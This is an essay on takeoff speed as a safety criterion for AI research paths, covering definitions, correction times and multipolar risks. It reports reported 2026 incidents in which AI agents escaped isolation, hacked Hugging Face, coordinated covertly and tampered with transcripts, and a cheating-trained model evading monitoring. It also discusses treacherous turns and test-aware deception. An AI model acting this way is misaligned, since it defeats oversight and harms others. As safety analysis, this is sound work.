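# Takeoff speed as a safety criterion for AI research paths

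## What is takeoff speed, and what does it mean to judge a research path by it?

Takeoff speed is the rate at which AI capability grows once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Takeoff begins with the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people. Researchers have long disagreed about how long it would take to get from there to systems far beyond human ability, with estimates ranging from days to decades.

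Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until the first general system exists. Two people may agree on 2030 and still disagree about how much the world will have changed by 2032. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that much of the remaining dispute about AI risk is about takeoff speed, and that many people who expect AGI within a few years but are not especially worried also expect a very slow takeoff or none at all.

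A research path is a programme for building general AI, with its own architecture and training method. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, are the most familiar path today. Some researchers would rather find the human brain's learning algorithm, copy a whole brain in software, or combine many separate AI services to do what a general system would do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, counted about a dozen quite different programmes in a 2021 comment on the forum question *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, and thought it likely that more than one would work. If he is right, people can choose between paths, and takeoff speed is one criterion they might use.

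### AI systems that do AI research

The pace might change when a general system arrives because AI research is intellectual work. A system that can do this work helps build a better system, which then helps more. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term suggests a program working alone on its own source code, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it much more widely. For Ord, it covers everything from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. By that definition the process has begun. Ord's examples of AI helping with AI research include a search for better training algorithms in 2016, a faster method of multiplying matrices in 2022, and, by 2026, writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

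The feedback is stronger when a project supplies more of its own input. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes searching 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement comes only slightly sooner. Now suppose Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, meals and journeys, and all of these improved by 10 percent at once. The employees might become nearly 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would start to matter. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

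*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month of research inside an AI company. Most of the company's computing power goes into one large training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week and debugs its code on even smaller models between those runs. Ideas that work at the smallest scale are tested at the next, and the best of those that pass go into the large run. If the company then had an AI system that could code as well as its best engineer, at thirty times the speed and in many copies, writing code would become perhaps a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that research as a whole would go only about five times faster, because the experiments would still have to run and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

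### From Good's argument to measures of speed

The expectation that machines would overtake people quickly is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

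Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he did not specify how long the designing would take or how much better the next machine would be. His argument is equally consistent with an intelligence explosion that takes a century and one that takes an afternoon. He also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Bostrom defined takeoff speed by how long it would take to get from a roughly human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. How much people could do about a takeoff depends on its speed. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing usages, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test systems of gradually increasing power. He judged a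 fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

Other writers set different thresholds for fast and slow takeoff. *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) calls a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow, so a three-year takeoff is "slow" in its terms and "moderate" in Bostrom's. Writers also choose different start and end points, and a figure like "three years" means little without them. Bostrom's takeoff ends with a machine intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. The researcher Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, uses an earlier start, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends takeoff when it could readily automate 100 percent.

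Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the economist Robin Hanson's side of an older debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted a measure of takeoff speed that did not depend on deciding when a machine counts as human-level, so *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses world economic output. It defines a takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* reports that Christiano compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster.

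A takeoff can count as fast by Christiano's test without any sudden jump in AI output, as a forum post called *A slow takeoff might still look fast* and its replies show. If AI labour adds to human labour and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy comes when AI output goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1 percent of human output, so the total had already roughly doubled. Ordinary growth supplies the small remainder, and the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy comes nowhere near doubling in the preceding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. In one reply, someone who appears to be Christiano raises his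 probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with most of it on scenarios close to the boundary.

Economic output can also fail to give any warning of a takeoff. In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to continue at about 5 percent a year until a powerful system killed everyone. The test would correctly classify his scenario as fast, but no one would be alive to apply it.

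A third measure, the progress multiplier, is the number of years of research progress at the earlier pace that fit into one calendar year. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two versions of the same project, one with AI help for its software research and one without. If the project without AI needs five weeks to match one week of the project with it, the multiplier is 5. They forecast a multiplier of 5 for the coding system described above, 25 for a system that also matches the best human researcher, and 2,000 for one far better than any human at every cognitive task. The multiplier converts research effort into calendar time. They thought that people working alone would most likely need about four years to get from the first system to the second. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 along the way, their simulation put the step at about 0.3 years.

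These forecasts rest heavily on judgment, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier forecast, in large part because the group now assumes less help from AI before that point.

Cotra applies the same idea to physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra asks how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make per calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work in 2028. On a classic fast view, a runaway feedback loop in software first speeds up AI research for some months, with little visible effect on the outside world, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives within months or even days. On the view Cotra labels slow, the loop also needs factories and chips, so it builds up gradually and visibly,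 but it still makes the world unrecognisable within a few years.

### Continuous but fast, slow but not late

Takeoff speed is how quickly capability grows, and continuity is whether it grows smoothly, along a trend that somebody could have extrapolated. People often use "slow" and "continuous" interchangeably, but growth can be both continuous and fast. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise. If a system's capability on some measure doubles every month, it grows by a little over 2 percent a day without ever jumping, and after a year it is 4,096 times its starting level. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of growth to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Davidson himself forecasts continuous but fast growth, with AI taking about three years to go from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them, and at most one more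 year to reach significantly superhuman systems.

A smooth trend helps people foresee a safety problem, and a long takeoff gives them time to fix it. A takeoff can be both smooth and fast, so people might foresee a problem but not have time to fix it.

As Christiano uses the term, a "slow takeoff" means that AI has larger effects sooner, for a given arrival date of the most powerful systems. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a powerful AGI, and he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. The other confusion is to read "slow takeoff" as "AI comes later", which is nearly the reverse of what he meant.

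Yudkowsky objected to holding that date fixed. He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so their view also puts the large effects further from today. Cotra partly agrees, since she expects slower takeoffs to go with longer timelines. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* leans weakly the other way, because in a smooth takeoff AI contributes to AI research from early on, which could bring everything forward. Nobody has settled which correlation holds, but takeoff speed and timelines can certainly vary separately. A commenter on the same post imagines that superintelligence needs 10^34 computing operations to train, and that the first AI able to transform the economy needs a third of that. Both might be decades away but only a year apart. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest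 path to AGI* advocates the opposite combination.

### The criterion

Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered which takeoff speed would be better, whereas most writing on the subject is about which to expect. They concluded that people who can influence the speed should generally push towards a slow takeoff, though they thought technical safety research should still prepare for a fast one, because so little other safety work would get done in that case. They then applied this conclusion to neuromorphic AI, which is modelled on the brain. People concerned with safety had argued against this research path because such a system would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure. But a system that is opaque to its builders may also be opaque to itself, which would make it worse at improving its own design and so make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they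 thought a slow takeoff was so much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that "we should perhaps prefer neuromorphic approaches".

That reasoning generalizes to a criterion for choosing between research paths. Other things equal, the preferable path is the one whose takeoff leaves people more time to find and correct faults. Other things are not equal in the neuromorphic case, because the opacity that provides the extra time also makes faults harder to find. The criterion alone therefore cannot settle whether the extra time outweighs the added difficulty.

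Judging a research path by takeoff speed depends on two premises, the first of which is that a slower takeoff is safer. Correcting a fault takes time because someone has to notice it, find the cause, build a fix and test it. If that takes three months, a ten-year takeoff leaves time for forty corrections in sequence, while a two-week takeoff leaves time for none. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid change will leave no time for "slow trial and error". The premise is widely held, but some people doubt it, and even the sympathetic post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* does not find slow takeoff unambiguously safer.

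The other premise is that research paths differ in takeoff speed, and that people can predict these differences before building the systems. This requires only a reasonably reliable ranking of the paths, not the length of each takeoff in months. But a ranking needs evidence, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord relied on an inference from opacity rather than a measurement. Someone who is sure that slower is safer but cannot tell which path is slower has no reason to favour any of them, and would have to slow the takeoff by other means.

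In 1965, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work, since the machines themselves would design them. A further difficulty, then, is that a path chosen for its slow takeoff keeps that advantage only as long as its systems, and whatever they design, stay on it.

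## Why would a slower takeoff make mistakes easier to correct?

Developers can start correcting a fault in an AI system only after it appears in the system's behavior, and the correction time runs from then until a tested fix is in use. Meanwhile, they keep building more capable systems, which may well have the same fault. The slower the takeoff, the less capable those systems will be when the fix arrives.

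### From a fault to a fix

Most of the steps of correcting a mistake were visible to the public in an incident at OpenAI in 2026. In July the company was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the number of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at roughly 1,200. OpenAI had set them to work separately, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer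 Anthropic, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was harmed and that the economic cost was minimal.

Noticing the fault seems to have taken longest. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. AI could speed up detection, since an automated monitor can read far more transcripts than any staff could. But Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem, and add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Some faults also appear only under unusual conditions. Running more copies of a model in more tests would produce those conditions sooner, but only if someone had thought to include them.

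OpenAI published its findings on August 26, roughly four to eight weeks after the incident. It examined, among other things, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop. AI can do some of this investigative work, but not yet all of it. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. There is also a lot to investigate. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known real-world harm.

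How long a fix takes to build depends on where the fault lies. If it is in the surrounding software, engineers can repair it quickly, and an AI system can write much of the code. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security protocols, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). If the fault is in what the model has learned, further training is the quicker fix, but it may not be enough. The developer may then have to train a new model, and a large training run can take three months or more. Testing can also be slow. An AI system can write thousands of tests and run them in parallel, but testing how a model behaves over a month of use still takes a month.

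AI speeds up the last step least, because it depends on people who have other work. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) gives a small example. On September 1, Anthropic's researchers described a model they deliberately trained to cheat. When they ran it in the company's coding tool, it tried to get around the monitoring in 38 percent of sessions, and in 86 percent when they gave it a more aggressive prompt. Two weeks later, Ball found, the tool's security page still warned users only about attacks from outside. This put nobody in evident danger, since the model was built for research and the version the researchers started from made such attempts in 2 percent of sessions or fewer. Still, a paragraph of documentation takes minutes to write, so the delay must have had some other cause. Laws and physical safeguards take much longer. Chan and colleagues think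 they can take years, so they want governments to prepare them before an intelligence explosion begins.

### How much progress passes before the fix

Suppose, for example, that the correction time is six months. If AI research continues at its earlier pace, developers will make half a year's progress before the fix is in use. If the progress multiplier is 2, they will make as much progress as used to take a year, and if it is 10, as much as used to take five years. If the multiplier rises during the six months, the calculation should use its average over that period.

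AI may also speed up the correction itself. If it does so by a factor *s*, the correction time falls from *T* to *T*/*s*, and with a progress multiplier of *m* the amount of progress that passes before the fix is

*m* × *T* / *s*,

in years at the earlier pace. For a *T* of six months this gives:

| Progress multiplier | Correction no faster (*s* = 1) | Correction twice as fast (*s* = 2) | Correction ten times as fast (*s* = 10) |
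|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.05 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |

The ratio of research speed to correction speed therefore matters more than either speed alone. By this measure, people are worse off if AI research doubles in speed and correction does not speed up at all, but not if both become ten times faster. The multipliers in the table are plausible. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) puts Anthropic's pace at twice that of the year before, and Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else held it back.

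How much AI progresses before a fault is corrected matters because the same fault does more damage in a more capable system. Amodei thinks that agents as badly behaved as those at OpenAI, but 6 to 12 months more advanced, might take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a worry rather than a measurement, but if his timeline is right, a correction that took six months would arrive with little or no time to spare, and any further acceleration would make it late.

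In practice *s* has an upper limit, because AI can speed up only some of the steps. Suppose half of the six months is work that AI can do, and the other half is a three-month training run that it cannot shorten. If AI does its half ten times faster, the correction still takes a little over 14 weeks, so *s* is only about 1.8. With a progress multiplier of 10, AI would advance as much before the fix as it used to in about 2.75 years. Even if AI did its half of the work instantly, that would fall only to 2.5 years.

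This example overstates safety work's disadvantage, because capability research also has to wait for training runs. If every new model takes three months to train, that limits how fast capabilities can grow too, unless the improvement from one model to the next gets larger. More efficient training would shorten the wait for both. Waiting puts safety work at a disadvantage only when it delays correction but not capability research.

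### Whether safety work would speed up as much

People who aren't worried about a fast takeoff can argue that there are no such waits, or none that matter. Safety research is intellectual work, much like the research that makes AI more capable, so an AI system that can do one can presumably do the other. Whoever owns the computers can decide how many copies of the system to assign to each. If so, *s* would rise along with *m*, and the speed of takeoff would make little difference.

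There is some evidence that AI systems can help with safety and defence. Chan and colleagues cite a case from April 2026 in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. They also expect defence to keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as computer security, because AI can do both. A system that finds a weakness in a program can often fix it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI systems that are carelessly built or misused.

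The argument is much weaker where a defence has to exist in the physical world. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both. Once released, a virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. If AI cut the design time of each to a day, the attacker would be nearly finished while the defenders still had most of their work to do. The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse, for instance if models that can help design a pathogen appear before adequate safeguards against their misuse. Chan and colleagues add in a note that even in computer security, defenders' organisational procedures may slow them down.

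Some safety research may also be slow to automate. Chan and colleagues expect early automation of AI research partly because it has many clear measures of success, such as whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing power. Parts of safety research have measures like this, and AI should speed those parts up. But there is no agreed score for whether a model is honest or only behaves honestly when it expects someone to check, and a system that optimised the available scores might simply produce models that pass the tests. People would then have to judge the results themselves, at human speed.

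Another difficulty is that the AI systems doing the safety research may themselves have the fault they are supposed to correct. Ord points out that when AI systems build their successors, a single unaligned system (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Chan and colleagues share this fear. A developer who worries about this has to check the AI's safety work, which uses up part of the time the AI has saved.

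Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. He lists technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond among the processes that might fall behind. The case is stronger for some of these than for others. Much of safety research could keep up if developers chose to give it enough of their AI labour. A company's board might decide somewhat faster by reading AI-written briefings. But it is hard to see how a tenfold speedup in AI research would make a legislature or a vaccination campaign ten times faster, so the speed of takeoff matters a great deal for mistakes that only processes like these can correct.

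### Learning from weaker systems

A slower takeoff gives people more time to correct mistakes. It may also make the mistakes easier to correct, because people would have longer to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take, so early safety researchers may solve problems that never arise and miss those that do. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period when they understood much better what they were dealing with and could aim their work accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the work several times more valuable.

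Cotton-Barratt and Ord put even more weight on the number of people who would join in. In a slow takeoff, concern about AI would have time to spread, and because the danger would look imminent, public support for dealing with it might match or exceed support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then be hundreds of times what people had done before. Much of it would happen in parallel, and a hundred teams cannot do in a week what takes one team a hundred weeks if each week's work builds on the last. They expect the quantity of work to outweigh this limitation, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for work that people have to do in sequence.

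Neither figure comes from a calculation, and both could be far off. A reader of the Cotton-Barratt and Ord essay asked whether its conclusions depended on how hard one expects the safety problem to be. The reply was that they did, but only modestly, because none of the arguments about the difficulty seemed very robust.

Events since then support the part about concern, at least among people in the field. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, co-wrote the Chan paper with the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic and others. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Such concern is still a long way from a public movement on the scale of climate policy. It also arose while AI was advancing fast, which suggests that people are alarmed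 by how near dangerous systems are, whatever the pace. A slower pace would give them longer to turn their alarm into research and institutions.

How much people can learn from weaker systems depends on how many there are and how long people use them. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would allow larger jumps in capability between releases, depriving society of the chance to learn from the ill effects of AI systems of intermediate power. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months. Before progress speeds up, each model is half a year's progress ahead of the last. With a progress multiplier of 10, each is five years ahead by the original pace, and society never uses the models that would have come between. The company could keep the jumps small by releasing ten times as often, but then each model would be the newest for only about 18 days, which is hardly enough time for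 users to discover its problems.

The OpenAI agents were a system of intermediate power in this sense. They were capable enough to break into another company's computers but not to do much harm there. If OpenAI's previous models had been too weak to attempt a break-in and its next ones strong enough to succeed on a large scale, nobody would have had this warning. The faults of a weak system don't always predict those of a strong one, which is one reason a slow takeoff may not help, but developers who have seen a fault once at least know to look for it again.

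Correcting mistakes also requires people who can still find them. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems as work is automated. An engineer who no longer writes the code is less likely to come across something odd in it, and after a few years may not recognise it as odd. By May 2026, AI systems were writing more than 80 percent of the approved code at Anthropic. A slower takeoff helps to the extent that it gives researchers time to understand each new design and to check each system before it helps build the next. It helps less with the loss of skill, which depends on how much of the work people hand over. If they hand over all of it, they may lose their expertise as surely in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, and perhaps more thoroughly.

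### Rivals and checks on power

Developers do not always correct their mistakes voluntarily. Sometimes a regulator, a court, a competitor or another government has to force them to, which is possible only while the developer, or whoever controls its systems, is not too powerful to compel. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to increase the risks of advanced AI by eroding such checks on power, outrunning society's ability to adapt, and weakening human oversight.

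Faster AI research widens the gap between competitors even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. At the earlier pace of research, a rival six months behind the leader is half a year's progress behind. Once the leader has spent six months at a progress multiplier of 10, the same delay amounts to five years of progress at the earlier pace. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

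Chan and colleagues describe how a state's modest lead in military research could become decisive, for example in cyberspace. A government that saw this coming might threaten or attack its rival first. Within a state or company, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers through targeted persuasion. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation, so someone trying to seize power could do without many of those who might now refuse. It would be very hard for anyone else to correct a mistake or deliberate abuse by a person in such a position.

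Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to produce a multipolar world, in which several parties have comparable AI systems. A company that had developed AI commercially would probably license copies for many purposes, and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, at least in the short term. It would also make the world less sensitive to the failure of any single system, including what they call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its users. If one system did this, the others might still work properly. Copies of the same model would give less protection, since they would share its faults.

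Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is unclear whether a multipolar outcome is better overall. A slow takeoff is also not the only thing that keeps rivals close. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology between developers could also preserve checks on power, and that better AI could even make the world more stable in fields where defence has the advantage. The six-month lag calculation holds only if the lag stays constant. If followers can copy the leader's methods faster as their own AI systems improve, the distance between them will grow less than the multiplier suggests.

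### What developers would do with the time

Extra time helps only if people have something useful to do with it. Amodei objected to the 2023 calls for a pause on these grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he recalls that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and he thinks there was no good answer then. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying how they might go wrong was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong with it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had made much the same point about nearsighted research, but Amodei could draw on the systems themselves. His argument implies that a year gained late, when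 researchers can examine nearly dangerous systems, is more useful than a year gained early.

Amodei names four areas of work, which Ball summarises. Operational excellence covers monitoring, isolating models during tests, and removing errors from training data and training environments. Alignment means training models to behave as they should. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, which Amodei hopes to use much as doctors use a brain scan. In testing and evaluation, developers need a wider range of tests, because more capable models are better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems. All four areas bear fairly directly on correcting mistakes. Better monitoring helps developers notice a fault sooner, interpretability should help them find its cause, and a wider range of tests makes them less likely to mistake a hidden fault for a repaired one.

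Ball objects that all four kinds of work produce knowledge that stays inside the company and doesn't help users decide whether to rely on the model. The objection has some force, since people outside a company cannot press it to correct a fault they have never heard of. But Amodei also wants the time for public deliberation about how society should use AI, which no company can carry out alone.

Estimates of how much time would be enough differ sharply. Amodei believes that if developers had even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment, this could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In November he proposed laws to govern the pace, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Replying for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the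 Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up their work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that in some realistic scenarios humanity will die out or lose control unless people significantly restrain AI development to give alignment research more time.

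None of them has a measured rate of progress in alignment from which to calculate the number of years, so these are informed guesses. The difference still matters for choosing between research paths. If Amodei is right, a path whose takeoff lasts a year longer could be much safer for that reason alone, whereas if Lifland is right, the extra year would help but cover only a small part of the time needed.

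## When would a slower takeoff fail to help, or do harm?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how many extra years would be enough, but both think extra years would help. Some writers doubt this, or accept it only under certain conditions. If they are right, takeoff speed may be a poor guide to which research path is safer.

### Faults that weaker systems do not show

Developers can start fixing a fault only once it appears, so slowing the takeoff before that point gives them no extra time to fix it. If a takeoff lasts five years and a fault first appears in the last month, they have one month to fix it, the same as if everything before that month had taken a week.

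In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason why a fault might appear late. An AI that could not take over the world has little to gain from trying, or even from thinking about it, so the first system to put much effort into scheming may also be the first dangerous one. Harms considers this a hard call and does not predict that it will happen.

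Yudkowsky describes a related weakness of tests in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Developers can safely run a test only if the system could not do great harm by failing it, and a capable system may notice that the stakes are low and behave well for that reason.

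A reply to Yudkowsky's essay quotes the AI researcher Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may start deceiving people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. The OpenAI agents that tried to tamper with their own transcripts are good evidence that some deception appears this early, but they can't show that all of it does, because nobody has a record of the attempts that worked.

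Passing many tests may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its true chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance stays at 20 percent, the system will pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. At 10 percent, it will pass all five 59 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they do little to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

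A 2020 forum analysis of takeoff speeds favours a slow takeoff on balance, but notes that many small steps are not automatically safer than one large one. If developers reach superintelligence in 50 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 40 percent. A single leap with a 30 percent risk would be safer. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so it helps only if the risk of each step falls by more than half. That is plausible, because engineers can reason more easily about a system that is nearly the same as the last one, but they would have to keep checking every step.

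### Projects that get only one try

Yudkowsky does not think a slower takeoff is enough for a project that has to succeed on the first try. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed was impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects people to have neither. In his view, the first critical try comes when there is enough machine intelligence to kill everyone if something goes wrong. Until then, people can experiment only on weaker systems, and what they learn has to carry over to the stronger ones because nobody would survive a failure to try again.

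This argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky complains that people keep reading it as if it did. He compares the problem to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France started building in 1929. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, long enough for them to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its forts before the next arrived.

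Long preparation may not be enough either. NASA approved the Mars Observer probe in 1984, launched it in 1992, and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines, and the engine exploded when it restarted. Engineers understood the physics and had eight years to prepare, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months in zero gravity.

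Even a working method of correction can break. Engineers built an earlier probe, the Viking 1 lander, to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander to fix it.

Clara Collier disputes the claim that there is only one try. In *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she argues that slow and continuous progress would give people more than one. In a reply to Harms, who defends the book, she says she expects a very wide range of capabilities at which AI systems exceed human experts but still cannot overthrow humanity single-handedly. Taking over the world might require new biotechnology, for example, and the biologists she has asked doubt that anyone could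 develop it without many slow experiments. What happens while AI systems are in that range would depend on how people respond.

Harms agrees that a long period with such systems would help, and he supports regulation to slow AI down. But he regards failures in that period as practice on related and probably easier problems, because people who have dealt with an AI that tried to take over and failed still haven't dealt with one that could succeed.

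Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions with lower stakes. He also questions whether every kind of critical try is inevitable. If the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI system, no single system will be able to take over, and a slow takeoff makes this easier to arrange. It is harder to ensure that no group of AI systems could take over together, because people may need some superintelligent systems to defend them against others. Yudkowsky replies to such proposals that the arrangement itself would have to work the first time.

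The two sides mostly disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones, and nobody has measured that. Another reply to Yudkowsky's essay treats the matter as a control theory problem, in which a system drifts off course at one rate and a controller corrects it at another. France misjudged both rates, and for Viking 1 the rate of correction fell to zero. In these terms, a slower takeoff reduces the rate of drift but cannot save a project in which correction has stopped.

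If Yudkowsky is right, a slow takeoff is not enough, but it could still be better than a fast one. His remark about a hundred years and unlimited retries implies that time and survivable failures are worth having. Suppose one research path had a 99 percent chance of ending in disaster and a slower one had a 95 percent chance. The criterion would correctly favor the slower path, but taking either one would still be a terrible idea.

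### Warnings that people ignore

Even if faults appear early, people may not act on them. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, uses the pandemic as a test case because countries had time to respond and could learn from earlier epidemics such as SARS. Despite warning signs in February 2020, many countries wasted a month in which they could have stocked up on protective equipment and expanded testing. In March, articles were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. A takeoff lasting years would leave more time than an epidemic that doubles within days, but people could waste that time too. According to Harms, AI developers already see a small but steady number of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course.

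The 2020 forum analysis suggests that a slow takeoff could make people less careful. The longer they live with useful and mostly harmless AI, the more alarmist any warning sounds. This reaction is partly reasonable, because each uneventful year is some evidence of safety. People may also stop checking AI's answers. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent suspects a trap behind every apparent blunder, but hardly anyone checks a calculator by hand. If people trusted AI the same way they trust calculators, they would probably miss occasional, subtle errors.

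Countries would also have more to lose by stopping AI development. They restricted the pesticide DDT after it had visibly harmed birds, and airships were already losing to aeroplanes before the *Hindenburg* burned. But the major nuclear powers have never cut their arsenals so far that they lost a credible deterrent. By the later years of a slow takeoff, AI would probably be closer to the nuclear case, since whole economies would depend on it.

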